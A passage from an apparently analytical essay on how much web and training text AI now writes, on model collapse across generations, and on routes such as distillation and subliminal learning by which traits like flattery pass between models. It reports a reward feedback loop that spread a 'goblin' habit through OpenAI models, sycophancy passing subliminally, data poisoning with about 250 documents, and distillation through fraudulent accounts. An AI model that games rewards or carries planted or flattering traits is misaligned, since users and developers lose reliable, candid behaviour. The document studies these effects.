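true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

The detection rate is the fraction of AI pages that the detector catches, which was about 73 percent for fully AI-generated English text in independent benchmarks. With those error rates, a true share of 33 percent would produce a flagged share of about 27 percent. The correction therefore adds only about six points, and most of the gap between the two studies must already exist in the raw results. (The team's full method is more elaborate. It adds a second detector for English pages, which judges how predictable the text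 is to a pair of language models, and lets error rates vary between kinds of page.)

The two teams also prepared the text differently. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and similar material, then excluded pages with fewer than 500 characters left. Pew Research Center used the body text of each page it sampled, which probably included more of this material and so lowered some scores.

I would not treat either figure as exact.

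The 10 percent figure is probably too low for pages with any AI text, because it isn't adjusted for pages that the detector missed. But Pangram's commercial version gave Pew Research Center similar totals on a subset of 62,370 pages, and it rarely flags human text as AI. When Visokay and colleagues tested a later version on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged only 2. These results are some reason to think that the share of English pages with a substantial amount of AI text is closer to 10 percent than to 33 percent.

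The estimate for other languages is less reliable. The free detector caught only 36 percent of AI texts in the non-English benchmark, so the estimate counts each page it flags as nearly three. If the detector catches more than 36 percent of AI texts on real pages, the true share is below 17 percent. The English estimate is biased downwards because the two detectors used for it tend to miss the same AI texts.

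Totals are also more reliable than classifications of single pages. The free and commercial versions of Pangram gave the same result for 96 percent of the pages in Pew's comparison, but most pages are easy to recognise as human. Pew's agreement statistics imply that roughly as many pages were flagged as AI-written by only one version as by both.

Small tests can make detectors look better than they are. Dolezal and colleagues reported perfect accuracy for Pangram on passages of more than 50 words, but they used only 20 AI and 20 human samples for each range of lengths. A detector that got one text in ten wrong could still classify 20 texts correctly by luck. Graphite used 6,000 AI articles, and its detectors missed at most 2 percent of them. However, models wrote all of those articles from simple prompts, and nobody edited them.

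All of these studies count pages or articles, but the formulas use the fraction of text written by AI. A long page with one AI-edited passage can count as an AI page, so AI's share of the words may well be lower than its share of the pages.

### What developers keep

Developers can train on older Common Crawl snapshots as well as the latest one. At the growth rates Visokay and colleagues measured, a developer that drew equally on every snapshot from January 2019 to August 2026 would get about 6 percent AI pages, compared with 24 percent in the latest snapshot. Removing duplicates would raise the 6 percent figure, because the same old pages appear in many snapshots. Including snapshots from before 2019 would lower it, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008.

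A developer that wants human text should choose pages by when a crawler saved them, not by the date shown on them. Graphite ran the detector Pangram on articles dated before ChatGPT's release. Pangram flagged 1.8 percent as AI-written, and Graphite counted these as false positives. On pages that Common Crawl saved before 2022, Pangram flagged only 2 in 20,100. Graphite's articles came from a recent crawl, so owners may have rewritten some of them with AI and kept the old date. Different versions of the detector and different kinds of page could also explain the gap.

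Filtering by type of site would also help. The most heavily linked domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, had AI text on 12 percent of their pages in August 2026, compared with 28 percent for the least linked. But developers more often filter with programs that score writing quality, and these could raise the share of AI text, since it is usually fluent and well organised. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), an open model, the chip company NVIDIA added three snapshots from 2025 and applied the same quality filters to them as to earlier ones.

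Some developers try to remove machine-made pages. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes filters against mass-produced and templated web content, meant to reduce the risk that training on such text makes the company's models worse. The description is one sentence long and gives no figure for how much the filters remove. Filters of this kind target spam, so they would probably miss a chatbot's essay on a personal site.

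Detectors could in principle catch that essay too, but *RAG Collapse* (2026), a study of chatbots that look up web pages before answering, warns that they easily misclassify text from models they weren't trained on and will probably find the task harder as models improve. Popularity is also an unreliable filter. Graphite says that AI articles mostly don't appear in Google and ChatGPT, but AI had written 42.7 percent of the references that *RAG Collapse* collected for its own prompts in June 2026.

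Developers may also have less reason to filter in future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) projects that, with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl text would outperform models trained on any of the filtered versions it tested. The computing power needed is enormous, up to about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The experiments also used text from before 2023, which contains little AI writing, so they don't show that a crawl containing a large share of AI writing would be equally harmless.

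### Text that developers generate themselves

Developers had models write most of the AI text in the training mixes they describe in detail, rather than collecting it from chatbot users' posts online. The usual method is rephrasing, in which a model rewrites an existing web page, for example as a set of questions and answers. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes how NVIDIA produced 2.1 trillion new tokens by applying five rephrasing prompts to good but not top-quality pages from 110 Common Crawl snapshots, the oldest from 2013. Alibaba's Qwen3 did the rewriting, so NVIDIA's model learned from text worded by another company's model.

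*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives the clearest accounting. It describes a model called Soofi S and lists every source in the training data, with the number of times each was used. Web text rephrased by AI made up about 30 percent of the first and longest phase of training. The comparable figure for Nemotron 3 Nano was about 32 percent. The full AI share of Soofi S's mix is higher because the mix also includes synthetic German text and machine translations. The developers trained the model on some of the rephrased text twice, while leaving out more than two trillion tokens of medium-quality web text.

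Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee, may have an even higher share of AI-written training data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text while preparing the model's training data. Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic text went into that mix once, about 40 percent of the mix was synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that filtered and synthetic web text together made up 49 percent of the first phase of training data for a larger NVIDIA model, and 38 percent of the second.

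Developers do this because good web text is scarce and training on it repeatedly helps less each time. In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025), the best models were trained on a mixture of real and synthetic documents. That gives developers a reason to keep some human text, though not necessarily to make it most of the mix.

Whether rephrased text counts as human depends on the trait. *BeyondWeb* (2025), which describes the approach behind Trinity's synthetic web text, reports experiments in which half the training text was a rephrased version of the other half. The rewriting added no new source material, so the facts and many of the opinions presumably still came from people. But Trinity's data company also asked models to make some pages sound more like teaching, which changes the tone. If a model turns an angry blog post from 2013 into a patient lesson, it keeps the information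 but removes the bluntness. Using text from before ChatGPT is not enough to preserve human tone if a model rewrites it first.

For a trait like flattery, rephrased text can reasonably be counted as AI text. If 30 percent of a mix is rephrased, and AI wrote between 6 and 24 percent of the rest, as in the pooled and latest crawls, the total AI share would be between 34 and 47 percent. For traits that rephrasing leaves unchanged, such as the political opinions in an essay, the relevant share could be much closer to 6 to 24 percent.

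Some synthetic text deals directly with values. NVIDIA's pretraining data for Nemotron 3 Ultra include multiple-choice questions about moral situations, with step-by-step reasoning written by a Qwen model. Text like this could raise the effective AI share for moral traits well above the AI share by word count.

These figures come from unusually open developers. According to the Soofi S report, developers commonly disclose only the total number of tokens. Without a breakdown, nobody outside a company can calculate the AI share of its training mix, and the most popular chatbots may be trained on quite different mixes from these.

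### Is human writing still independent?

Human text limits selection only to the extent that people don't write like chatbots. In Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, the Berkeley professor Dan Klein asks what future models will learn from if people stop creating knowledge independently of AI. The same concern applies to tone and values.

Web pages now sound more like AI. Bestvater and colleagues found that on pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes became about twice as frequent between 2023 and 2026, and constructions such as "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled. But AI wrote many of those pages, so the figures don't show that people have changed how they write.

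Scientific writing has a similar problem. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (Bentley, Vidiella and colleagues, 2026) analysed millions of abstracts from a preprint server. Dashes and words such as "crucial" and "showcase" became sharply more common from 2023. A scientist may have picked up these habits from a chatbot or asked one to edit the abstract, and the text looks the same either way. But vocabulary grew slightly faster than before, and the most common words changed more from year to year, so AI-influenced writing isn't necessarily more uniform in every respect.

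Speech gives better evidence that people pick up at least some vocabulary from chatbots, because people don't usually have a chatbot edit what they say in conversation. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (Han, 2026) describes work by Yakura and colleagues on recordings of spontaneous speech. Words that ChatGPT used unusually often became disproportionately more common in speech after its release. In a randomised experiment by the same team, people who encountered a particular word in a conversation with an AI were more likely to use it after the conversation ended.

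Speakers may also drop the words they pick up from AI. The use of "delve", one of the words ChatGPT is best known for using, rose after ChatGPT's release and then fell in several categories of podcast. Han suggests that once listeners recognise a word as typical of AI, speakers may start to avoid it. But newer models also use "delve" much less, so either change could explain the decline. Han concludes that the evidence doesn't show human language as a whole converging on AI style.

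If people avoid whatever sounds like a chatbot, the human average could move away from AI text, and human writing would then pull new models back harder than it does in the formulas. But people can only avoid the habits they notice, and a slightly warmer tone is much less noticeable than "delve". It could spread among human writers without anyone thinking of it as an AI habit.

The evidence so far covers words and punctuation, and none of these studies measured whether people have become more flattering or less honest in their own writing. Measuring that will get harder because detectors rely on AI style, and they may flag the writing of a person who has absorbed enough of it. Researchers who estimate false positives from pre-2022 pages would then count some human writing as AI. Visokay and colleagues allow their detectors' error rates to change after that period, but they have no comparable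 set of recent pages known to be human-written.

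## What happens when models learn from earlier models' text over several generations?

When a large part of a corpus comes from earlier models, small changes can build up from one generation to the next. Researchers have tested this on a small scale by training a model, having it write text, training the next model on that text and repeating the process. Most of these experiments involve no competition between models, so they are better evidence about sampling drift and learner bias than about selection. They also show which effects of repeated training can be prevented by human text.

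### Model collapse

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) describe "model collapse", in which models' output pollutes the training data of their successors, which then learn a distorted version of the original data. Rare cases disappear first. Later, the output becomes much less varied and hardly resembles the original data.

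Three kinds of error can build up over the generations. The first is sampling drift, which happens because a finite sample leaves out some rare items. The second occurs when a model is too simple to represent the data exactly, and the third when its training procedure favours some solutions over others. More data doesn't remove the last two, and they amount to learner bias if they push in the same direction each generation.

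Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation of every passage, and trained the next model on those continuations. The first model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34 on real articles. When later models trained without any of the original text, their perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also trained on a random tenth of the original text, the increase was minor. However, the models wrote by searching for highly probable continuations, which discards unusual wording even when the sample is large. The experiment therefore doesn't separate sampling drift from learner bias.

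Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that most such studies discard the old data in every round, whereas developers tend to keep it and add more. They pretrained small language models on simple children's stories. Prediction error rose with each generation when each model's stories replaced the previous set, but stayed level or fell when they were added to it. The larger amount of data wasn't the main reason, because error still rose, though more slowly, when they trained models on purely synthetic sets of the same growing size. Keeping a fixed set of original stories prevented collapse here, even though GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, not humans, had written them.

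Keeping old data doesn't preserve everything. In a similar test with pictures of faces, keeping old data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses seemed to disappear from the generated images. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes, citing other researchers, that a model trained on the accumulated mix of real and generated data is worse than one trained only on real data.

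For simple linear models, Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove that the error stays below a fixed limit if each generation's data is added to a growing pool. Each new batch makes up a smaller share of the pool (half for the second, a third for the third, and so on), so its random errors have less effect. The expected squared error depends on the squares of these shares, so it grows in proportion to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

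Random errors partly cancel over generations, but selection for flattery shifts models in the same direction every time. Suppose that developers keep all old text, never add new human text, and in each generation add a batch of AI text as large as the original human text. If S is the selection differential, the successive shifts are S/2, S/3, S/4 and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The tenth model, whose corpus is one tenth human, would be about 1.9S more flattering than people, and the hundredth about 4.2S. Keeping old text can therefore prevent collapse while selection continues to change the models.

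### How much human text keeps output varied?

In the Wikipedia experiment, one tenth of the original text was enough to prevent most of the decline. But Gilestro found that a percentage is the wrong way to express the requirement. Suppose that each generation learns from m real samples and a much larger number of samples from the previous model. The share of the original diversity that survives in the long run is then about

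2m / (2m + 1)

Including one real sample in the training set each generation keeps two thirds of the diversity, and including ten keeps 95 percent, regardless of the size of the rest of the training set.

Any two items from the latest model's output can be traced back through the generations along two lines of descent. If each generation trains on n inherited samples and m real ones, the chance that both lines lead to the same inherited sample in a given generation is about 1/n, and the two items are then identical. The chance that either line leads to a real sample is about 2m/n, since there are two lines and m real samples. If that happens first, the items are as different as two independent draws from the real data. Reaching a real sample is 2m times as likely as reaching a shared one, so it happens first in 2m out of every 2m + 1 cases. A larger training set makes both events rarer in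 the same proportion, so its size doesn't affect this fraction.

Biologists have long known the same result for animals. A common rule in conservation is that one migrant per generation is enough to keep a small population from losing too much genetic diversity, whatever the population's size.

Gilestro also tested the effect of real data on a network that draws thirty kinds of handwritten digit, the ten numerals in three stroke thicknesses. Without real data, each new network learned only from the previous one's drawings, and after fifteen generations the thirty kinds had become one blurred shape. When real digits made up about 10 percent of the training set, all thirty kinds survived. An exact simulation, with a different set of items, needed only about 5 percent real data to keep 95 percent of its diversity. Gilestro attributes the difference to the network's bias towards its most common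 outputs.

A rare item can disappear even when overall diversity stays high. If one human text in ten thousand contains a certain kind of criticism, a sample of ten thousand human texts has only a 63 percent chance of including it. The human text also has to be about the right subject. In another simulation, Gilestro divided a thousand items into ten topics. About half of a topic's rare items survived when all the real data concerned that topic, but only 7 percent survived when the same amount of data was spread over all ten.

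A pretraining corpus is so large that even a 1 percent human share would include a huge number of human texts. Sampling drift is therefore unlikely to eliminate something as common as blunt book reviews, though it could eliminate rarer forms of bluntness.

### Why the number of human texts isn't enough

The number of human texts protects diversity, but their share of the corpus limits the effect of selection. Suppose two developers each train a review-writing model every generation, using 1,000 new human reviews. One adds 1,000 AI reviews and the other adds 99,000. Users slightly prefer flattering reviews, which gives a selection differential of half a percentage point.

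| Human reviews | AI reviews | AI share | Diversity kept, without selection | Eventual rise in flattering reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | over 99.9% | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 99,000 | 99% | over 99.9% | 49.5 points |

The last column uses the earlier formula, aS/(1 − a), where a is the AI share. Sampling drift affects the two developers equally, because a larger sample weakens drift as fast as it dilutes the human reviews. A larger sample does not weaken selection, since users prefer flattering reviews just as much when there are 99,000 of them. The second developer also keeps receiving human reviews, so candour never disappears completely, but there are too few to keep the average from shifting. The threshold that Ferbach and colleagues proved is likewise a share of the training data.

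Research on data poisoning suggests that the number of documents can also matter for some traits. In the case Gilestro cites, about 250 documents were enough to teach a rare behaviour to models of very different sizes. Presumably nothing else in the corpus showed the models what to do in that situation, so additional text didn't weaken the effect. Flattery is different because the corpus contains many examples of people reacting to one another's work.

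Real data can also provide a standard for selection. Gilestro simulated sixty agents over eighty generations and, in one version, scored them only on how well they agreed with the rest. The agents converged on a wrong answer. Gilestro acknowledges that a rule rewarding agreement was bound to produce this result. A developer who lets models grade one another's answers risks a similar outcome.

### What survives in public text

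Riis studied both drift and selection in public text, using models that predict each word from the two words before it. The drift experiments started with the works of Arthur Conan Doyle, Jane Austen and Charles Darwin. In each generation, the model rewrote all or part of the corpus. After twelve complete rewrites, 41 to 47 percent of the original vocabulary and only 17 to 21 percent of the original three-word sequences remained. When the model rewrote only a quarter of the corpus each time, 83 to 86 percent of the vocabulary remained.

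However, rewriting less of the corpus only delays the loss. A word's expected frequency stays the same under drift, but the random changes add up until the word either vanishes or fills the entire corpus. A word that fills k of the M positions in the corpus eventually vanishes with probability 1 − k/M, whatever fraction the model rewrites each generation.

This is compatible with the finding that keeping old data prevents collapse, because the two studies keep different data. Riis keeps a random part of the current corpus, which may itself be AI text, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues never delete the original data. A developer that trains only on the latest web crawl is closer to Riis's setup, and also using old archives brings it closer to that of Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

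Drift can be harmless or even useful. When Riis added unusual spellings to Austen's text, repeated rewriting reduced their number but also removed rare words.

Riis distinguishes two kinds of rule for selecting what gets published. Under a descriptive rule, agents publish what they generate without checking it against any standard, however long they deliberate first. Riis proves that the stable endpoints of this process are shallow, meaning that a short window of preceding words predicts the next word as well as a longer one does, so any longer-range structure in the original text is lost.

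Under a normative rule, agents favour text that meets some standard, such as correctness or novelty, which can let longer-range structure survive. For example, a mathematical proof can be much longer than the stretch of text a model takes into account. If only valid proofs get published, the public record keeps structure that the model couldn't have maintained by itself.

A rule can be normative in this sense without being good. Code either passes its tests or fails them, but Riis notes that selection in open-ended prose may just reinforce what editors and audiences already like. A website that promotes the most flattering reviews would preserve flattery, much as a journal preserves valid proofs. Selection for finished results also removes the failed attempts that could have taught later models how to search for an answer.

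These models are far simpler than chatbots and have nothing like an assistant's character. Riis uses them because they allow exact proofs, and doesn't claim that modern language models follow the same equations.

### Gender bias

In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) measured how repeated training affects a social bias. They started with 27,752 human-written biographies, divided equally among 28 professions, and a Qwen model with half a billion parameters. The model learned from the biographies, wrote new ones and trained on those, for five rounds. In one version, it continued the first thirty tokens of real biographies, so about half of the training text was still human. In the other, it wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples.

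The researchers then asked the model to identify people's professions, such as nurse or physician, from real biographies. Their bias score averages the squared differences between the model's success rates for men and for women. They also gave the model a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, on which guessing would score 25 percent.

| Round | Bias, continued biographies | General knowledge | Bias, whole biographies | General knowledge |
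|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42% | 13.2 | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42% | 16.4 | 41% |
| 2 | 15.4 | 40% | 18.8 | 39% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 36% | 15.6 | 29% |
| 4 | 20.4 | 34% | 13.9 | 27% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32% | 13.5 | 25% |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear. The first round with continued biographies supports this well, since the bias score rose by a fifth while general knowledge hardly changed. The evidence from later rounds is weaker because general knowledge fell in them. Perplexity improved throughout, but the researchers measured it on each round's own training text, so this may only mean that the text had become more predictable. In the version with whole biographies, bias eventually returned almost to its starting level, but by then the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge.

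In another version of the experiment, every round restarted from the same model, so only the text carried over. General knowledge fell less, to 39 and 37 percent, but the bias scores still ended at 17.9 and 18.9.

The model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. This is a learner bias that exaggerates associations already in the data. Selection can't explain the change, because nobody selected among the biographies. Sampling drift probably isn't the main cause, because it would have moved professions in random directions. The experiment covers one small model and one sort of text, but it shows that a trait can change considerably when about half of the training text is human.

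*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that such exaggeration is common and that many biases have grown with each new generation of models. That trend is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, because successive commercial models also differ in size and post-training.

### Political lean

Repeated training doesn't always exaggerate a trait. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, trained models with one to two billion parameters on tweets by US senators. They prepared five sets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing. In each of twenty generations, they fine-tuned a fresh pretrained model on a sample from a growing pool of human and AI tweets. A larger language model rated the political lean of the results.

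Very left-wing and very right-wing sets led to more moderate output. Moderately left-wing sets led to output further left, and moderately right-wing sets to output that leaned left. A single attractor somewhat left of centre could produce all these shifts. Strongly partisan tweets also became rarer and neutral ones more common.

This is most likely learner bias again, because nobody chose tweets for their politics and sampling drift would not consistently favour neutral ones. The attractor's location is less certain, because the measurement depends on what the rating model classifies as neutral. The experiment also covered only small models, light fine-tuning and American politics.

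Kovač and colleagues also varied the share of AI text, but measured quality and variety rather than politics. On a set of ordinary tweets, there was almost no decline when AI wrote one sixteenth of the new text. The decline was larger at one eighth and one quarter, then levelled off at about one half. The simple formula for learner bias instead puts most of the increase at high AI shares. But the formula describes the eventual result, which twenty generations may not be enough to reach when old text stays in the pool.

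Another of their findings is a problem for the argument from the corpus. They trained models on a mixture of Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter text and had them write all three kinds. The decline in each kind's quality and variety depended almost entirely on the human text of that kind. Only three of the 21 statistically significant relationships linked different kinds. This fits Gilestro's result that real data protect only the topics they cover. If traits behave the same way, a vast amount of human writing in novels and forums might do little to stabilise how an assistant talks to users.

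### Do different starting points lead to the same place?

If learner bias is strong enough, a chain of models should end up in the same state whatever text it began with. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested this with two models of about 7 billion parameters over ten generations. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model in every generation, so only the text carried changes forward. Some chains began with ordinary human text and others with artificial text with perfectly regular grammar. They added no human text after the start.

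The main measure was how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 and then fell to 0.31 in the chains from human text, and rose from 0.52 to 0.54 and then fell to 0.33 in the chains from artificial text. Guo and colleagues see this as consistent with a theorem that a long enough chain of idealised learners will reflect the learners' own expectations and retain nothing of the original data.

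The two endpoints are close, but the score in the chains that started from human text was still falling quickly at the end, so it isn't clear that those chains had reached a final state. The starting scores were also fairly close together. Longer chains with more varied starting points would make a better test.

Other changes were easier to recognise as learner bias. Irregular verb forms declined by 43 percent, and "wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third generation. Rhetorical questions and other constructions that depend on context disappeared earlier than basic sentence structures. Some of this loss comes from the sampling settings, which excluded the least likely words at each step. A blunt or ironic tone may depend on some of the same constructions, but Guo and colleagues measured grammar, not values.

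The researchers also tested two filters that each kept 70 percent of the text. The final score was 0.33 with or without random filtering. When a larger model kept the passages that best conveyed their content, the score stayed at 0.48. Selection can therefore counteract learner bias even without human text in the later generations. By the same logic, a filter that selected flattering passages could sustain a level of flattery that the models would otherwise lose.

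### When a judge picks the training data

Another experiment tested selection on traits more directly. A researcher fine-tuned Qwen and OLMo models with 4 and 7 billion parameters to either favour risky gambles or describe their own coding habits as insecure. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt, a judge kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait again on a scale from 0 to 1.

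Multiplying the spread of the trait among the six answers by the correlation between the trait and the judge's preferences gave an estimate of the selection differential, which is how far the kept answers differed from the rest. This estimate accounted for 80 percent of the variation across 367 rounds. After training, the model's trait was usually close to the average of the kept answers. Using that average as the prediction gave a typical error of 0.08, compared with 0.13 for predicting no change.

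Inheritance was strong, as expected when a model trains only on selected answers. If the training text were mostly human, the next model would take on only a fraction of the difference produced by selection. The experiment is therefore a better guide to post-training on a model's own answers than to pretraining.

The results fit selection much better than learner bias. In one run, the answers had climbed almost to the top of the risk scale when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always preferred the least risky answers, and the trend reversed. A constant learner bias would have kept pushing toward riskier answers.

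Most of the change happened in the first few rounds, then levelled off. In one case, the answers had become so similar that the judge had little to choose from. When the researcher added answers from the original model, variety returned and the trait began to move again. Human text might likewise pull the average back while also helping selection continue, because it keeps supplying both candid and flattering examples for users and filters to choose between. The simple formula leaves out this second effect because it holds the selection differential constant. When the AI share is low, the pull should still dominate, because the limit derived from Ferbach and colleagues' work applies however varied the text is.

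The researcher tried each of these interventions only once and tested just two traits over a few rounds. Chance also mattered more than the formula suggests. Some runs that differed only in their random seed moved in opposite directions, because the judge came to favour the trait more in some runs and less in others as the available answers changed.

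## By what other routes do a model's traits reach its successors?

Human writing can dilute a chatbot's influence only in the pretraining corpus, where it mixes with the chatbot's text. In the experiment with the judge, a preference for risky gambles passed from round to round without this mixing, because the model trained directly on the answers the judge had kept. AI companies train models on answers from their best models in much the same way. They also build new models from old weights, train on users' ratings, and decide which of a popular chatbot's habits its successor should keep. A successful model can gain influence through all of these routes, and adding human text to the corpus does little to limit any of them.

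### Learning from the best model available

In distillation, a developer trains a student model on a teacher model's answers or word probabilities. Developers want a teacher that is good at the task, so better models tend to have more students.

A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distilling American models had become mainstream industrial practice in China (AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). In one early project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. A US official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several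 factors.

Developers can also switch quickly to a new teacher model. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign run by one of them, MiniMax, the company redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. A new chatbot's text would take far longer to spread across the web and be collected in another developer's crawl.

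The earlier formula shows roughly how much this could matter. Suppose that a fraction h of a new model's flattery comes from imitating existing chatbots' answers in post-training, and the rest comes from a pretraining corpus with an AI share of a. The new model then inherits h + (1 − h)a of the selected chatbots' distance from the human average, instead of a. At an AI share of 10 percent, the eventual shift is 0.11S without imitation, where S is the selection differential. It rises to 0.23S if a tenth of the trait comes from imitation, and to 1.2S if half does. None of the studies here measured h for flattery, but even a fairly small h can matter more than the AI text in the pretraining corpus.

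S could be larger too. In the example of two chatbots that praise 60 and 40 percent of mediocre poems, S was 5 points because the flatterer wrote three quarters of the AI text. If every developer used the flatterer as its only teacher, S would be 10 points.

However, the companies that Anthropic accuses wanted Claude's skill at coding, reasoning and using tools. Flattery would spread this way only if the model that was best at coding also happened to flatter people, and bluntness would spread if that model were blunt.

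It is also unclear how much of a teacher's manner a student can pick up from technical answers. *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, argues that it could be a lot. If a model learns from post-training what sort of character would give the answers it is trained on, as the persona selection model holds, then training it on an earlier model's answers teaches it to be like that earlier model. The neutral stance on immigration that Bhatia and colleagues' model apparently picked up from GPT-3.5 fits this argument, although it came from ordinary conversations, not code.

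A teacher model can also pass on its preferences by grading a student's answers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude as a reward model by having it grade answers against a set of criteria. A reward model's scores determine which answers another model learns to give. A student trained this way could acquire some of Claude's preferences without training on much of its text.

### A habit that grew across generations

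Companies also train new models on text from their own earlier ones. OpenAI says the "ideal responses" it uses in post-training come from both people and existing models. This probably helped a strange habit grow in 2025 and 2026.

The word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers after the release of GPT-5.1, and more common again with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins. In 76 percent of the datasets that OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage playful language had given higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

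The reward applied only when the model was using the Nerdy personality. But as training went on, the model also mentioned goblins more often without that personality, and the increase was nearly proportional. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which some rewarded answers contained goblins, the model wrote more such answers, and the company then used model-written answers in further training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the post-training examples for GPT-5.5, along with too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

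This case closely resembles the imaginary chatbot that rated every question out of ten. People rarely put goblins in their explanations, so the island model predicts that the habit would die out at a low AI share if it could spread only through the corpus. Instead it grew over several releases within about half a year. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the growth came from reused answers and how much from the reward itself, which may also have affected GPT-5.5. There is no sign that competition between companies played a part. But the case shows that a trait can pass between commercial models by a route where human text offers no protection.

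### Subliminal learning

A developer could try to remove a trait by deleting every training example that shows it. This may not work because of subliminal learning, in which a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from data that has no apparent connection to it. In the best-known example, researchers told a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. When they trained another copy of the model on those lists, it came to prefer owls too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) cites other studies in which sycophancy passed between models in this way.

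*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Researchers can often push a model towards a trait by adding a fixed pattern, called a steering vector, to its internal activity. Telling a model that it loves cats has much the same effect as adding a "cat" pattern, which also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A student that started as a copy of the same model can predict those numbers better if it acquires the pattern, which also makes it like cats.

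The researchers tested this by removing the pattern from the teacher while it wrote its lists. Students trained on those lists hardly acquired the preference. For four animals, including raccoons and frogs, adding the pattern never made the model name the animal as its favourite, and students didn't pick up a preference for those animals either.

This would also explain why the effect is mostly specific to one model. A pattern's effect on numbers depends on the details of a model's weights, and another model represents cats differently. When the researchers added a model's own trait patterns to its activity, it became better at predicting number lists it had written under the influence of those traits. But OLMo, a model from a different family, became worse at predicting Qwen's lists when they added OLMo's own patterns for the same traits. Training OLMo on Qwen's numbers would therefore not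 push it toward those traits.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) examined how closely related a teacher and student model have to be for a trait to pass between them. It used Pythia models with 160 million parameters, some of which differed in their starting weights (the random values a model has before pretraining) or in the order in which they were trained on the same text. Each teacher learned to prefer a certain animal and then generated number sequences to train the students. Control students were trained on numbers from a model without the preference. A run counted as successful if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any of the control students did.

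| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median gain in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Subliminal learning therefore doesn't require shared starting weights or a shared data order, but it is far weaker without them. In another family of models, it also occurred when both the starting weights and the corpus differed, with a median gain of 2.5 points, compared with 9.6 when the teacher and student were the same model. Transfer between unrelated models was occasionally strong, and one Pythia student gained 61 points. But the largest gains often came after such long training that the student got worse at predicting ordinary text.

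Based on these figures, number lists or other unrelated text from one company's chatbot should have little subliminal effect on a rival's model, or on a new model that the same company pretrains from scratch. The effect should be strongest between versions of one pretrained model, such as successive updates to GPT-4o.

Related pairs no longer had a consistent advantage when Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's word probabilities. In this method, the student writes text and the teacher assigns a probability to each possible next word. Students acquired the preference whether or not they were related to the teacher. The method is less subliminal than it looks, because the teacher still gave "bear" a higher probability than usual even though the text contained no animals. When the researchers excluded animal names from a version that used only the teacher's most likely words,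 most of the effect disappeared, and almost none remained when a Pythia model with 160 million parameters taught one with 410 million. A company has these probabilities for its own models and for any model whose weights are public, but usually not in full for a rival's chatbot.

Blank and colleagues' explanation probably isn't complete. They found that subliminal learning required a common type of training algorithm, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight, but Tang and colleagues got the effect without it. Dubiński and colleagues also transferred traits that a single pattern reproduces poorly. They trained a teacher to count letters, then trained a student built from the same model on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27 to 60 percent, while the best steering vector they found raised it only to 49 percent.

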